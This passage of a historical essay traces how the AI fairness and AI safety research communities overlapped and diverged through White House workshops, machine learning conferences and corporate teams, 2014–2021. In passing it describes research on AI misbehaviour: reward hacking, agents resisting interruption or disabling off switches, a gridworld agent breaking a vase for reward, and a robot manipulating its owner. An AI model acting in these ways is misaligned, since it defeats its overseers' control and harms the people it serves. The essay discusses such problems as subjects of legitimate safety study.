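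Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, doubted that robots could care for the elderly at all, and suggested paying human carers more. She objected to using the technology, whereas the Pittsburgh organisers wanted to make people confident enough to use it. NYU Law reported that Crawford, who chaired the symposium with Meredith Whittaker, asked "who gets to decide how these systems work".

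Carnegie Mellon's programmes list 26 speakers over the two days. Boing Boing's announcement for New York lists 11 people, including the two chairs, and at least three others spoke: Felten, the city's deputy mayor Alicia Glen, and Jason Furman, President Obama's chief economist. Of these 14, only Felten, who was running the workshop programme, had also spoken in Pittsburgh. A complete list for New York, including the experts in the private session, might show more overlap. Even the incomplete list has three names in common with Seattle's: Crawford, Felten and the White House adviser R. David Edelman. All three appear in Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an account of the Seattle meeting.

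The two communities still overlapped somewhat. Anupam Datta, who spoke in Pittsburgh, had run the experiments on job advertisements shown to men and women that O'Neil described after the Montreal workshop. Nine days after his talk, the New York panellists cited research with the same finding. Suleyman had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference on AI safety.

### What the public sent in

The White House also invited written comments and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints extracts from those that discussed safety or the long term. Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed four topics that he considered ready for funding:

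- overseeing a system that rarely gets feedback from people
- making sure that people can interrupt it
- preventing reward hacking
- inferring what people want when they do not behave rationally

The Association for the Advancement of AI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it called for a new, publicly funded discipline of AI safety engineering. The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI assumed machines could become conscious, though MIRI's and Bostrom's arguments did not depend on that assumption. Google discussed both communities' work in its submission. It recommended *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and praised Moritz Hardt, a co-founder of FAT/ML who by then worked at Google, for his research on "short-term questions of bias and discrimination". MIRI chose these extracts for their relevance to safety, so they do not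 show how many of the 161 respondents wrote about discrimination.

### Fairness and safety in one chapter

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, published its report on 12 October. The report covered fairness and safety in the same chapter. According to the report, fairness problems arise when AI makes important decisions about people, and safety problems when AI controls physical equipment. In both cases, engineers have to prevent unintended behaviour and produce evidence that justifies other people's confidence.

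The Council also recorded that justice and fairness were a common theme at the workshops in Seattle, Washington, D.C., and New York, while the theme in Pittsburgh was the need to learn from the engineers of aircraft, bridges and power plants.

To show that bias does not require a biased programmer, the Council used Hardt's example of the program that looks for false names, which Wallach had also used in Montreal. In the Council's version, the program may learn that a first name is suspicious if nobody else in the data has it. Suppose the data cover 9,900 people from a majority and 100 from a minority, all using their real names, and each group has its own stock of 1,000 equally common first names. The chance that nobody else shares a given person's name is

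- minority: 0.999^99 ≈ 91%
- majority: 0.999^9,899 ≈ 0.005%.

The program would therefore flag nearly every member of the minority as suspicious and almost nobody else. The minority would suffer only because it is small, even though the data represent the population accurately and the program applies the same rule to everyone.

The Council took a remedy from the safety workshop, where Moore had argued that because nobody can fully understand these algorithms, developers should list many possible bad outcomes and test for each one. The Council applied this safety idea to a fairness problem, the photo program that had labelled dark-skinned people as gorillas. The program had passed its general accuracy tests, but a special test of how it labelled faces, with people checking the results, might have caught the error. Moore's method catches only the failures that someone has thought to list, and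 Soares and Fallenstein had rejected testing as a sufficient safeguard against superintelligence for much the same reason.

The Council's 23 recommendations gave fairness more practical support than safety. The Council recommended that federal agencies using AI to make important decisions about individuals take extra care that the systems were effective and fair. It also recommended that agencies paying for such systems in states and cities review the terms of their grants. Its main recommendation on safety, which came with no money or conditions, was that AI researchers, safety engineers and their professional societies keep working towards a mature field of AI safety engineering.

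### Should superintelligence affect policy?

The Council agreed with the private-sector experts it had consulted that general AI, which would match people across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. But its main argument for giving superintelligence little weight in current policy was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. This argument did not depend on the forecast. The Council thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with present ones, such as security, privacy and safety, and to invest in some research on longer-term capabilities. This list of present risks omits fairness, although fairness takes up much of the later chapter.

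If one policy is best whether or not the danger is real, the government does not need to know how likely the danger is. This logic is sound, but it is difficult to show that the best policy is the same in both cases, and the Council offered little evidence for this.

Take a hypothetical research programme on long-term control that costs $50 million. It improves present systems by $30 million in any case, and is worth another $1 billion if the fears are justified. If p is the probability that they are, the expected gain in millions of dollars is

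30 + 1,000p − 50 = 1,000p − 20.

The programme is worth funding only if p is above 2 per cent, so the government has to estimate p. If the benefit to present systems were $60 million instead, the programme would pay for itself even at p = 0, and the Council's argument would hold. The argument therefore holds for research that is useful straight away, such as testing self-driving cars, but not for much of MIRI's work in logic, which had few immediate uses.

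The submissions give the Council more support on regulation. Soares, of MIRI, asked for technical research and cooperation between developers, and recommended "against broad regulatory interventions". If even MIRI did not want new restrictions, believing in the danger made little difference to what the government should regulate in 2016.

The speed of progress left more room for conflict. The Council wanted a steady increase in basic AI research and quoted Furman, who had said in New York that his biggest worry about AI was that there would not be enough of it. He was discussing productivity and jobs in *Is This Time Different?* (Furman, 2016). But someone who expected general AI to be dangerous might want safety research to advance first, and Bostrom had proposed slowing down dangerous technologies.

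The argument also weakens as general AI gets closer, because less time remains to change course. The Council partly allowed for this by asking officials to watch for milestones. One was a robot as good as a person at all routine housework. Another, which large language models have since reached, was transfer learning. For example, a program trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

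Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" for general intelligence. He thought that if general intelligence took decades to arrive, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do.

### Reception and aftermath

MIRI called the result "very promising" and found the recommendations on general AI reasonable, even though the Council had concluded that MIRI's main concern should have little effect on policy. MIRI was pleased that the White House had discussed the subject seriously and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. SSEC's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* was more critical. It objected to the Council's comparison of AI with mobile computing and described the appearance of life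 on Earth and the evolution of the human brain as better comparisons.

Crawford responded within days, before AI Now existed as an institute, in the *Nature* article she wrote with Calo. They found that there was no agreed way to assess AI's lasting effects, and the Council's recommendations would not have provided one. An agency can verify that a risk score is accurate and fair today without learning what ten years of its use will do to a neighbourhood. The Council did acknowledge the need for a strong research community outside the technical disciplines to study AI's effects, but only in a footnote.

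Other readers simplified the dispute. Boing Boing's *AI's blind spot* (2016) summed up the *Nature* article with a line from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist who had spoken in Seattle. Domingos had written that people were afraid of computers smart enough to rule the world, when they should worry about the stupid computers that already ruled it.

The Council had set a deadline for only one of its recommendations, a second report on automation and jobs by the end of the year. The White House published it on 20 December, as Robohub (2016) reported. Obama left office a month later. The other recommendations were not law, so the new administration could ignore them, including those on fairness in federal grants and on monitoring progress towards general AI. The AI Now symposium, which did not depend on the White House, continued.

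## Machine learning conferences as shared ground

Both communities wanted the attention of the people who built machine learning systems. Those people met at a few large conferences, mainly NIPS and ICML, and judged one another partly by what they presented there. From 2014, both communities ran events at these conferences, sometimes in the same week.

### What a workshop is

The main programme of a machine learning conference consists of papers that reviewers have selected from the whole field and a few invited talks for everyone. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the conference. Researchers propose a topic and, if the conference accepts it, choose their own speakers and papers. In their call for proposals, the organisers of NIPS (2017) described workshops as informal forums for medium-sized audiences, and encouraged controversial issues and open problems. They also invited proposals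 for symposia, late-afternoon and evening sessions on broader themes for the main audience, and were particularly keen on ones about AI's impact on society.

A workshop lets a new group get a room and a respected name on its programme before it has persuaded the field's reviewers that its problem matters. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) co-sponsored one in 2016 for this reason. According to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, such workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". But many workshops run at the same time, so each tends to attract people who already care about its subject.

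The NIPS (2016) workshop book lists 28 workshops in Barcelona on 9 December 2016. At 11 a.m., in a hotel, Rich Caruana was explaining the pneumonia program that had misjudged patients with asthma, a case Crawford and Calo had discussed in *Nature* two months earlier. The safety-minded workshop had a talk on causal inference at the same hour in Room 113, so nobody could attend both. Causal inference is the study of what would have happened if people had acted differently, which was the question the pneumonia doctors needed to answer.

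### Who organised what

The table is selective, and a dash does not mean that nothing took place.

| Year | Fairness | Safety and reliability | Mixed events and shared topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | FAT/ML (NIPS) | – | – |
| 2015 | FAT/ML (ICML) | – | AI, Ethics and Society (AAAI); Algorithms Among Us (NIPS) |
| 2016 | FAT/ML (held separately, New York) | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild (ICML and NIPS) | AI, Ethics and Society (AAAI); Interpretable Machine Learning (NIPS); Machine Learning and the Law (NIPS) |
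| 2017 | FAT/ML | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild (ICML); Aligned AI (NIPS) | AI, Ethics and Society (AAAI); Human Interpretability (ICML); Interpretable Machine Learning (NIPS) |
| 2018 | FAT/ML (ICML); first FAT* conference | – | First AIES conference |
| 2019 | FAT* conference | SafeAI (AAAI); Safety and Robustness in Decision Making (NeurIPS) | Safe Machine Learning (ICLR); Debugging Machine Learning Models (ICLR) |

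The 2015 symposium Algorithms Among Us came closest to an early joint meeting. Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan organised it, with help from the Future of Life Institute. The symposium's three panels covered near-term effects, the arrival of general AI, and research priorities, according to the institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). Cambridge Semantics, a software company whose analytics director took part, reported that Nick Bostrom sat on the last panel with Cynthia Dwork, who had co-written an influential definition of fairness as treating similar people similarly. The organisers' announcement, *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), lists privacy, military robotics, employment and liability as the main topics, but not discrimination, which had also been left off the list in Puerto Rico that January.

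The safety community's first regular workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, had a deliberately ordinary subject. ICML's 2016 listing describes it as how to be confident that a system will keep working when its inputs change, with self-driving cars as an example. Two of the six organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at MIRI, but a researcher could attend without having any opinion about superintelligence. At the NIPS edition that December, speakers discussed aircraft collision avoidance and debugging tools. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016), Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who reported regularly on these conferences, picked out three of the workshop's 29 papers as relevant to long-term safety.

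Aligned AI, held at NIPS on 9 December 2017, was more openly about the long term. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike spoke on learning from human feedback and learning reward functions, and Owain Evans on human judgement. The law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield compared an AI's objective to a contract, which can never cover every eventuality and which the parties may exploit. In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues had asked how to align systems with the values and goals of "society at large", a question fairness researchers could have helped answer. No founder of FAT/ML, Data & Society or AI Now was listed as a speaker.

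A few people were active in both communities. Weller is the clearest case. At ICML in Sydney in August 2017, he helped to organise a workshop on interpretability one day and Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild the next (ICML, 2017). Seven months earlier, he had given a talk on value learning at Asilomar. Smitha Milli, who co-organised the second Sydney workshop, later presented papers at FAT*. Dwork spoke at Algorithms Among Us and at the first FAT* conference. Apart from such individuals, the organising committees overlapped little.

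By 2019 some organisers of the reliability workshops were also working separately. At ICML on 14 June, Weller ran a workshop on learning with people in the loop, while Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang ran one on security and privacy (ICML, 2019).

### The Trouble with Bias

An invited talk in the main programme reached far more people than a workshop could. Kate Crawford gave a keynote called "The Trouble with Bias" at NIPS 2017 in Long Beach, California, a conference attended by nearly 8,000 researchers. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience* noted that her talk contained no equations.

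Crawford distinguished two kinds of harm. A harm of allocation occurs when a system unfairly withholds something, such as a mortgage. According to a summary of the talk on Packt Hub, a site for programmers, these harms happen at a particular moment and are easy to count. A harm of representation occurs when a system reinforces a group's low standing, even if it denies no one anything. These harms build up slowly through people's attitudes and are harder to measure, but Crawford thought they led to the harms of allocation.

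The advertisements Sweeney studied show how the two kinds of harm are connected. An advertisement suggesting that a woman has an arrest record might lead an employer who sees it to refuse her a job. The mathematics of fairness that Chouldechova and others had developed suits harm from decisions such as refusing a job or a loan, because one can compare a loan decision with whether the borrower repaid. A page of search results has no such outcome, so much of the community's best-known technical work did not apply to the harm that Crawford considered more basic.

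She also questioned a common remedy, "scrubbing to neutral", in which engineers remove troublesome data or associations. Gizmodo gave the example of Google's image search, which in 2015 returned almost entirely men for "CEO" until the company rebalanced the results. Rebalancing requires someone to decide what balanced means. Suppose a tenth of chief executives are women and the first page has 20 pictures. Showing two women would repeat the existing inequality, while showing ten would match an ideal of equality but misrepresent the present, so neither choice is neutral.

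Crawford had developed the distinction that year in a paper with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, written for a conference on the history of computing. Wallach was also a programme chair of NIPS 2017, and Microsoft's *Debugging data* reported that she and her fellow chairs introduced fairness, accountability and transparency as a new subject area. Researchers could now submit fairness papers to the main programme under that heading.

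Wired described the keynote as an ethical wake-up call, and Boing Boing (2017) called it brilliant and thought the advice at the end was the best part. In the safety community, Krakovna (2018) listed the talk in *Deep Safety* among the things she had particularly enjoyed. These reviewers were sympathetic, and their comments do not show what the other researchers in the hall thought.

Krakovna classed the keynote as "near-term AI safety", which she considered mainstream by then, and wrote that long-term safety was slowly becoming mainstream too. Another keynote speaker, the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, ended his talk by asking how to make machines care about what people care about, given that the machines might one day be smarter. The same main audience could therefore hear both communities' concerns in one week.

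The Future of Life Institute held a workshop on value alignment in Long Beach that month and put discrimination on the agenda, which it had not done in 2015. The institute asked what values "we" would want AI to learn, and added that "we" was "a term to be defined". The artist Stephanie Dinkins spoke about AI and social equity, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell spoke about machines that manipulate people.

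### Interpretability

Both communities wanted to know why a model gives the answers it does. According to the abstract kept by NeurIPS, Barocas and Hardt asked at the first FAT/ML workshop for classifiers that were expressive yet easy to interpret. In her talk at NIPS 2017, Krakovna argued that interpretability could help with long-term safety. For example, if engineers want an agent to be indifferent to being switched off, they could look inside it for a representation of the off switch and check whether that representation affects its decisions.

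An engineer looking for an off switch inside an agent needs evidence about what the agent will do in new situations, and it does not matter if only an expert can follow it. But a defendant with a high risk score needs reasons that she and her lawyer can dispute. Krakovna wrote that understanding AI systems would matter less if they never made mistakes. That is reasonable if the purpose is to prevent accidents, but a court would owe the defendant an explanation even if its score were always right.

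At the 2016 interpretability workshop, Finale Doshi-Velez said that asking for "interpretability" was as vague as asking for "good predictions", and that researchers should break it down into concrete objectives. This vagueness let people with different purposes attend the same session. Caruana's method was useful for these different purposes. It was often about as accurate as opaque models, despite the common assumption that a model people can read must be less accurate, and doctors could find and remove the misleading patterns themselves.

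### Robustness to changed data

Distributional shift, the gap between training conditions and later ones, was a central topic of both Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild and Aligned AI. Fairness researchers raised the same concern by asking who is in the data. Wallach, for example, advised anyone building a dataset to check whether it represents the population they want to model.

One safety paper from NIPS 2017, "Inverse Reward Design", shows why a solution may not carry over. Suppose designers train a robot in places without lava, so their reward function does not account for it. When the robot first meets lava, it cannot tell whether the designers would want it to seek, avoid or ignore it, because all three would have led to the same behaviour in training. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had the robot treat all three as possible and choose cautiously, so it stays away. Krakovna pointed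 out that such a robot might avoid everything new, "whether it be lava or gold".

For a lender, "new" can mean a person from a group that seldom appears in its records. Take a hypothetical lender with records of 2,500 majority borrowers and 25 minority borrowers, 90 per cent of whom repaid in each group. The statistical uncertainty in a repayment rate is roughly √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), where n is the number of borrowers. A cautious lender might subtract twice this amount from each group's rate:

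- majority: 90% − 2 × 0.6% = 88.8%
- minority: 90% − 2 × 6% = 78%.

If the lender requires 85 per cent, it accepts the majority applicants and rejects the minority ones, even though both groups have repaid equally well. The same caution that keeps a robot out of lava would have a disparate impact in this case.

The two communities rarely cited each other on these topics. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues and Crawford and Calo each mentioned the other community's work only briefly. Both communities could draw on older work in statistics and machine learning, such as methods of correcting for unrepresentative samples, so they could work on the same problem without each other's papers.

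### A joint workshop in 2019

The most deliberate attempt to bring the communities together was *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at the deep learning conference ICLR. Krakovna was one of its organisers. The workshop divided the field into three parts: specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). Fairness came under specification, next to reward hacking and side effects, on the reasoning that a hiring model that copies old prejudices and a robot that knocks over a vase are both following an incomplete statement of what people want. This scheme does not cover cases where an employer wants the hiring model to be prejudiced.

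The organisers involved people from both sides. The workshop's website (ICLR, 2019) lists more than 40 researchers, apparently the reviewers. They include Barocas and Joshua Kroll, who had both been at the first FAT/ML workshop, as well as Christiano, Leike and other alignment researchers.

About 100 people attended the Safe ML workshop at ICLR, according to *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019). Of the 35 accepted papers, five were on long-term safety, two were on fairness, and fourteen were on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a system fail. This mix reflected what people had submitted rather than the organisers' plan. Fairness researchers also needed the workshop less by then because they had the FAT* conference.

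One of the five long-term papers was about a household robot that predicts whether its owner will want coffee. The robot might wake him early, because a tired man's answer is easier to predict. Russell's *Human Compatible*, published that year, gives a similar example in which social media algorithms change users to make their behavior more predictable. This long-term safety problem therefore had a present-day equivalent that fairness researchers could also have studied.

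The panellists agreed that better interpretability would help with every safety problem, and they wanted social scientists to have more say in how researchers define fairness. But they warned that near-term and long-term problems are often similar but don't have the same solutions.

The same conference had a separate workshop on debugging models. It covered systematic mistakes in models for hiring, bail, parole and lending, which its organisers called "safety challenges" (ICLR, 2019). Deborah Raji, who had audited commercial face analysis for bias, spoke there. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University spoke at both workshops. At the one on safe machine learning she argued, as Caruana had, that interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

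### Two conferences in one month

Two conferences on the social effects of AI began in February 2018. FAT* grew out of the fairness workshops, while the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) had a broader subject. One of the two professional societies behind AIES, the Association for the Advancement of AI (AAAI), had already hosted three annual workshops with almost the same title. The programme of the *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017) ranged from ethics teaching for AI practitioners to social attitudes towards AI "rebellion", and included a talk called "An Argument Against Artificial Intelligence". A paper about a machine that resists its operators fitted AIES more easily than it would have fitted FAT*.

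AIES was a natural place for the communities to meet, but it did not become the safety community's equivalent of FAT*. In 2021 Dean and colleagues described FAccT (the renamed FAT*) as a strong centre of interdisciplinary thought in computer science. They wrote that AI safety still had no independent conference, only regular workshops and panels at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, and talks at laboratories such as CHAI and OpenAI.

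This left the safety community more dependent on general AI conferences just as the fairness community was becoming less dependent on them. Timing and distance also made it harder for the two communities to meet. *SafeAI 2019*, an AAAI workshop whose organisers wanted to bridge short-term and long-term issues, took place in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, two days before FAT* opened in Atlanta, more than 7,000 kilometres away.

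## Fairness and safety teams inside the same companies

By October 2017 DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, employed one group of researchers to study AI safety and another to study AI's effects on society. The two groups were separate teams, even though they were not separated by conference schedules or long-distance travel. Google and Microsoft also had specialist groups. Some measured bias in existing models and datasets, some decided whether a product was acceptable, and some studied how future systems might go wrong.

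### DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board as part of the deal. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind and also gave money to MIRI, told The Guardian that the promise of a board was one reason DeepMind accepted Google's offer, which as far as he knew was not the best financially. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the board had met but was still learning about the issues. A year later the company still refused to name the members or say what they discussed.

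Five years after the sale, Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that the two companies had signed a contract giving the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind might create. If the report is right, the board's main power was over a system that did not exist. One source said that all three of DeepMind's founders were on the board. The terms are uncertain because Hodson's sources were mostly anonymous and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions.

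DeepMind handled oversight of its work with British hospitals very differently. In 2016 it appointed a panel of outsiders, published their names and left them free to criticise the company in public. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017, reportedly because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, replied that being able to speak openly gave members more influence than Bracken had expected. Nick Bostrom defended the secrecy of the main board, arguing that it dealt with long-term questions, where doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly. The hospital work was more urgent because DeepMind was already using patients' records.

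The technical safety group had formed by about the end of 2016, when Business Insider reported that it had three new recruits but could not find out when it had started. The recruits were Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute; Jan Leike, who was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute; and Pedro Ortega, who had a doctorate in machine learning.

The group's best-known early paper was *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small simulated worlds to test for problems such as side effects and resistance to interruption. An agent in one of these worlds tries to earn as much reward as it can, while the researchers grade it on a second score that it cannot see. Suppose an agent earns 50 points for reaching a door and loses one for each step. A short route takes 10 steps but breaks a vase, and a safe route takes 14. If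 the researchers deduct 20 points for the vase, the scores are:

| Route | Reward the agent sees | Researchers' hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Short, breaks the vase | 50 − 10 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Long, leaves the vase alone | 50 − 14 = 36 | 36 |

The agent prefers the short route, although the researchers want it to take the long one. Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem because the reward doesn't match what the designers want. When the reward does match and the agent still behaves unsafely, for instance because conditions have changed since training, they call it a robustness problem.

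Fairness researchers used a similar method. Developers train a lending model to make few errors overall, and an auditor then grades it on something it wasn't trained for, such as equal error rates for majority and minority applicants. The main difference is that the auditor has real applicants to count. Safety researchers looking for examples of badly specified goals could have found many in fairness papers.

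DeepMind announced its other team, DeepMind Ethics & Society, on 3 October 2017. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, its leaders, Legassick and Harding (2017), gave it two aims: to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct AI's effects. Their two examples of groundbreaking work were Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms and Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo's work on AI's wider social consequences. A year earlier, Crawford and Calo had cited research on interruptible systems, part of it DeepMind's own, as an example of an inadequate response to concerns about AI. Legassick and Harding wrote that all AI should remain "under meaningful human control" but did not mention the technical safety group.

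Temperton (2017), in *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*, reported that the unit had taken 18 months to prepare and had about eight staff, with plans for around 25 within a year. The New York Post, in *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017), named its six unpaid outside fellows, who included Bostrom, the economist Diane Coyle and Ed Felten, who had run the White House workshops and was by then back at Princeton. The Verge Today (2017) reported that the unit would work with the AI Now Institute and the Leverhulme centre in Cambridge. DeepMind was therefore willing to have both communities advise one unit, though it put the engineers who worked on safety elsewhere.

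### Google Brain and OpenAI

At Google, the two lines of work came out of the same division. Researchers at Google Brain, the company's main machine learning group, helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. Margaret Mitchell, who had trained in computational linguistics, founded the Ethical AI team in 2017, according to a profile on Google's blog. Fortune (2021) places her team inside Google Brain as well.

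The team seems to have come about more through Mitchell's efforts than through any plan of Google's. Alex Hanna, one of its researchers, said in BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* that it began because Mitchell "pushed for it to be a team". In December 2017, the month of Crawford's keynote at NIPS in Long Beach, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Brain, and another senior Google researcher went to a dinner there hosted by Black in AI, a group that Timnit Gebru had co-founded. Dean suggested that she join Google. Gebru had doubts because friends had told her about harassment and discrimination at the company, but she accepted after Mitchell offered to lead the team with her.

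Gebru had studied computer vision at Stanford, where she used large collections of public images to learn about society. She came to Google from a fairness group at Microsoft, according to her short biography, *Timnit Gebru*. She was first author on the proposal for datasheets, and Mitchell was first author on the one for model cards. Both proposals deal with datasets and models that somebody already wants to use. Her move and Leike's suggest that people changed employers without changing communities. Gebru kept working on fairness when she went from Microsoft to Google, and Leike worked on safety while holding posts at both DeepMind and Oxford.

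OpenAI was a much younger organisation, but within six months of its founding one of its researchers had co-authored *Concrete Problems*, and by 2019 it also had a policy director, Jack Clark. The model card it published with GPT-2 used a form of disclosure that Mitchell's team had developed at Google. OpenAI could adopt the format from a published paper without a merger of teams.

### Microsoft

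Microsoft's fairness researchers worked mainly in a group at its New York laboratory called FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. In a 2018 job notice, FATE named three members, Crawford, who had co-founded AI Now; Hanna Wallach, who had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop; and Solon Barocas, who had co-founded that workshop. FATE also promised junior researchers that they could set their own research agenda, as in a university. Its members now draw on sociology, anthropology and law as well as computing.

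Microsoft's Aether committee, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", had more direct influence over products. Eric Horvitz, then director of Microsoft Research, founded it with the company's president, Brad Smith, in 2016, according to the *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website, though the page also gives 2017 as the committee's first year. Horvitz chaired it. By April 2019 it had more than 100 employees as members and reported to Smith and to Harry Shum, the head of AI and research, according to Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019).

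In 2017 one of Aether's working groups drew up criteria for "sensitive" uses of AI. A proposed product needed special review if its use or misuse had a significant probability of doing any of the following:

- causing serious physical or psychological injury
- affecting someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, housing or a job
- restricting human rights, including freedom from discrimination.

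A surgical robot and a program for screening tenants would therefore go through the same review. The reviewers considered how Microsoft had decided earlier cases and took the hardest new cases to the full committee. Their advice led Microsoft to limit some deals and turn down others. GeekWire reported that Horvitz told an audience in Pittsburgh that the committee "has teeth" and had lost the company significant sales. He was hardly a neutral judge of his own committee, but the lost sales suggest that it did more than write principles.

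Horvitz had also helped organise the Puerto Rico conference on AI safety, so he knew the long-term arguments. But Aether's criteria applied to products that someone at Microsoft wanted to sell. A theoretical study of whether a future agent would disable its off switch did not need the committee's approval, and would not have helped a sales team decide how to handle a customer.

### Would one team have been better?

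There are good practical reasons to keep product review separate from research. Reviewers have deadlines because customers are waiting, and urgent cases tend to crowd out work that might take five years. Reviewers also need authority over colleagues, while researchers need the freedom to follow questions that may lead nowhere. Microsoft separated the two in 2019, when it moved reviews of sensitive uses from its Aether committee to a new Office of Responsible AI. This left Aether more time to advise on new problems.

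The work also required different skills. Someone who builds simulated worlds for learning agents may not know how to interview welfare claimants, so a combined team would still have had to divide up the work. A fairness researcher might also reasonably have feared that a shared budget would favor preventing extinction over preventing harms such as unfairly refused loans, because extinction sounds like the larger danger.

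This case is weaker for research teams. FATE and DeepMind's safety group both wrote papers, and neither was mainly approving products. Both faced the problem that a formal objective can leave out something people care about. Fairness researchers could have offered safety researchers many documented failures with identifiable victims, and learned from them a more general account of why optimising the wrong measure goes wrong. Working together might also have exposed weak assumptions. For example, a fairness researcher could have asked who chooses the hidden score in a simulated world, and what happens when two people would choose different ones.

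Pushmeet Kohli, a principal scientist at DeepMind, raised a different objection to specialist teams in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism. He said that people building a bridge don't leave its stability to a few "bridge not falling down engineers", because stability is part of the whole design. Kohli argued against separating safety from the rest of AI research, but his reasoning applies equally to fairness. If a separate team tests for bias after the engineers have finished, the engineers have less reason to think about bias themselves. His argument supports spreading both concerns across a company more than merging small fairness and safety teams.

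No company tried both separate and joint teams under similar conditions, so the harm from separation is hard to judge. I think it led to missed research rather than to any particular accident that a joint team would have prevented.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI gave the companies a place to meet both communities. Researchers from Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in New York on 28 September 2016 (DeepMind, 2016). According to Conn's *Partnership on AI* (2016), the first co-chairs were Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. Both had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and Suleyman later joined AI Now's advisory board.

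In May 2017 the Partnership on AI admitted 22 more organisations, including Data & Society, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Leverhulme centre. They joined for different reasons. Data & Society (2017) complained that "utopian dreaming and dystopian anxiety" surrounded AI, and offered research on how people lived with it. The Future of Humanity Institute chose to focus on one of the Partnership's themes, "safety-critical AI". That autumn the Partnership admitted another 21 members, including AI Now, Russell's centre at Berkeley (CHAI) and the Future of Life Institute.

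Almost every institute that mattered to either community now belonged to the Partnership on AI. Its members held their first full meeting in Berlin in October 2017. After that meeting and some surveys of members, the Partnership created working groups on labour and the economy, safety-critical AI, and fair, transparent and accountable AI, according to AI Matters (2018), a newsletter for AI researchers. In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), the Partnership's executive director told a committee of Congress that members chose which groups to join. An institute could therefore join and still spend its time with people who already shared its interests.

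The fairness group had 70 members when it began work in London, according to the Partnership on AI's *"Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI" Working Group launches in London* (2018). The safety group first met two weeks later, on 24 May, at Microsoft's offices in San Francisco, as the Partnership on AI announced. Each group had one co-chair from a company and one from a non-profit, a rule that Lyons said would give all members a seat at the table. The Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters* names them:

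| Working group | Company co-chair | Non-profit co-chair |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical AI | Ashish Kapoor, Microsoft | Peter Eckersley, Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| Fair, transparent and accountable AI | Verity Harding, DeepMind | Edward Felten, Princeton University |

Both heads of the fairness group had ties to DeepMind's ethics unit. Harding was one of its leaders, and Felten was one of its unpaid fellows. None of DeepMind's technical safety researchers led either group.

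The safety group's subject was broader than its name suggests. Its charter, *Safety-Critical AI*, covered urgent problems in medicine and transport as well as longer-term ones. The members asked, "Who defines what it means for a technology to be safe?", and how users and regulators should influence the answer. The organisers of FAT/ML were asking almost the same thing about fairness that year. The Partnership had given the question to the two working groups separately, though they could have taken it up together.

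### What became of the teams

Microsoft's fairness group has lasted. Crawford, Wallach and Barocas were all still on Microsoft Research's staff list in early 2026. According to her Microsoft Research biography, Wallach also leads the company's Sociotechnical Alignment Center, which focuses on evaluating and measuring generative AI. Wallach belongs to the founding generation of fairness researchers, and her team's name now includes "alignment", which was once the safety community's word. Aether still advises Microsoft's leaders, and its specialists studied GPT-4 months before its public release.

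Google's Ethical AI team lost both of its leaders within three months. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper that raised ethical concerns about AI systems Google had helped to develop. She said Google had fired her, but Google said she had resigned. Mitchell announced in February 2021 that Google had fired her. Current and former employees quoted in The Star's *Google ethical AI group's turmoil began long before public unravelling* (2021) said the team had been in trouble for at least two years by then, and described disputes over how Google handled complaints of harassment, racism and sexism. Merging the team with safety researchers would not obviously have resolved any of these disputes.

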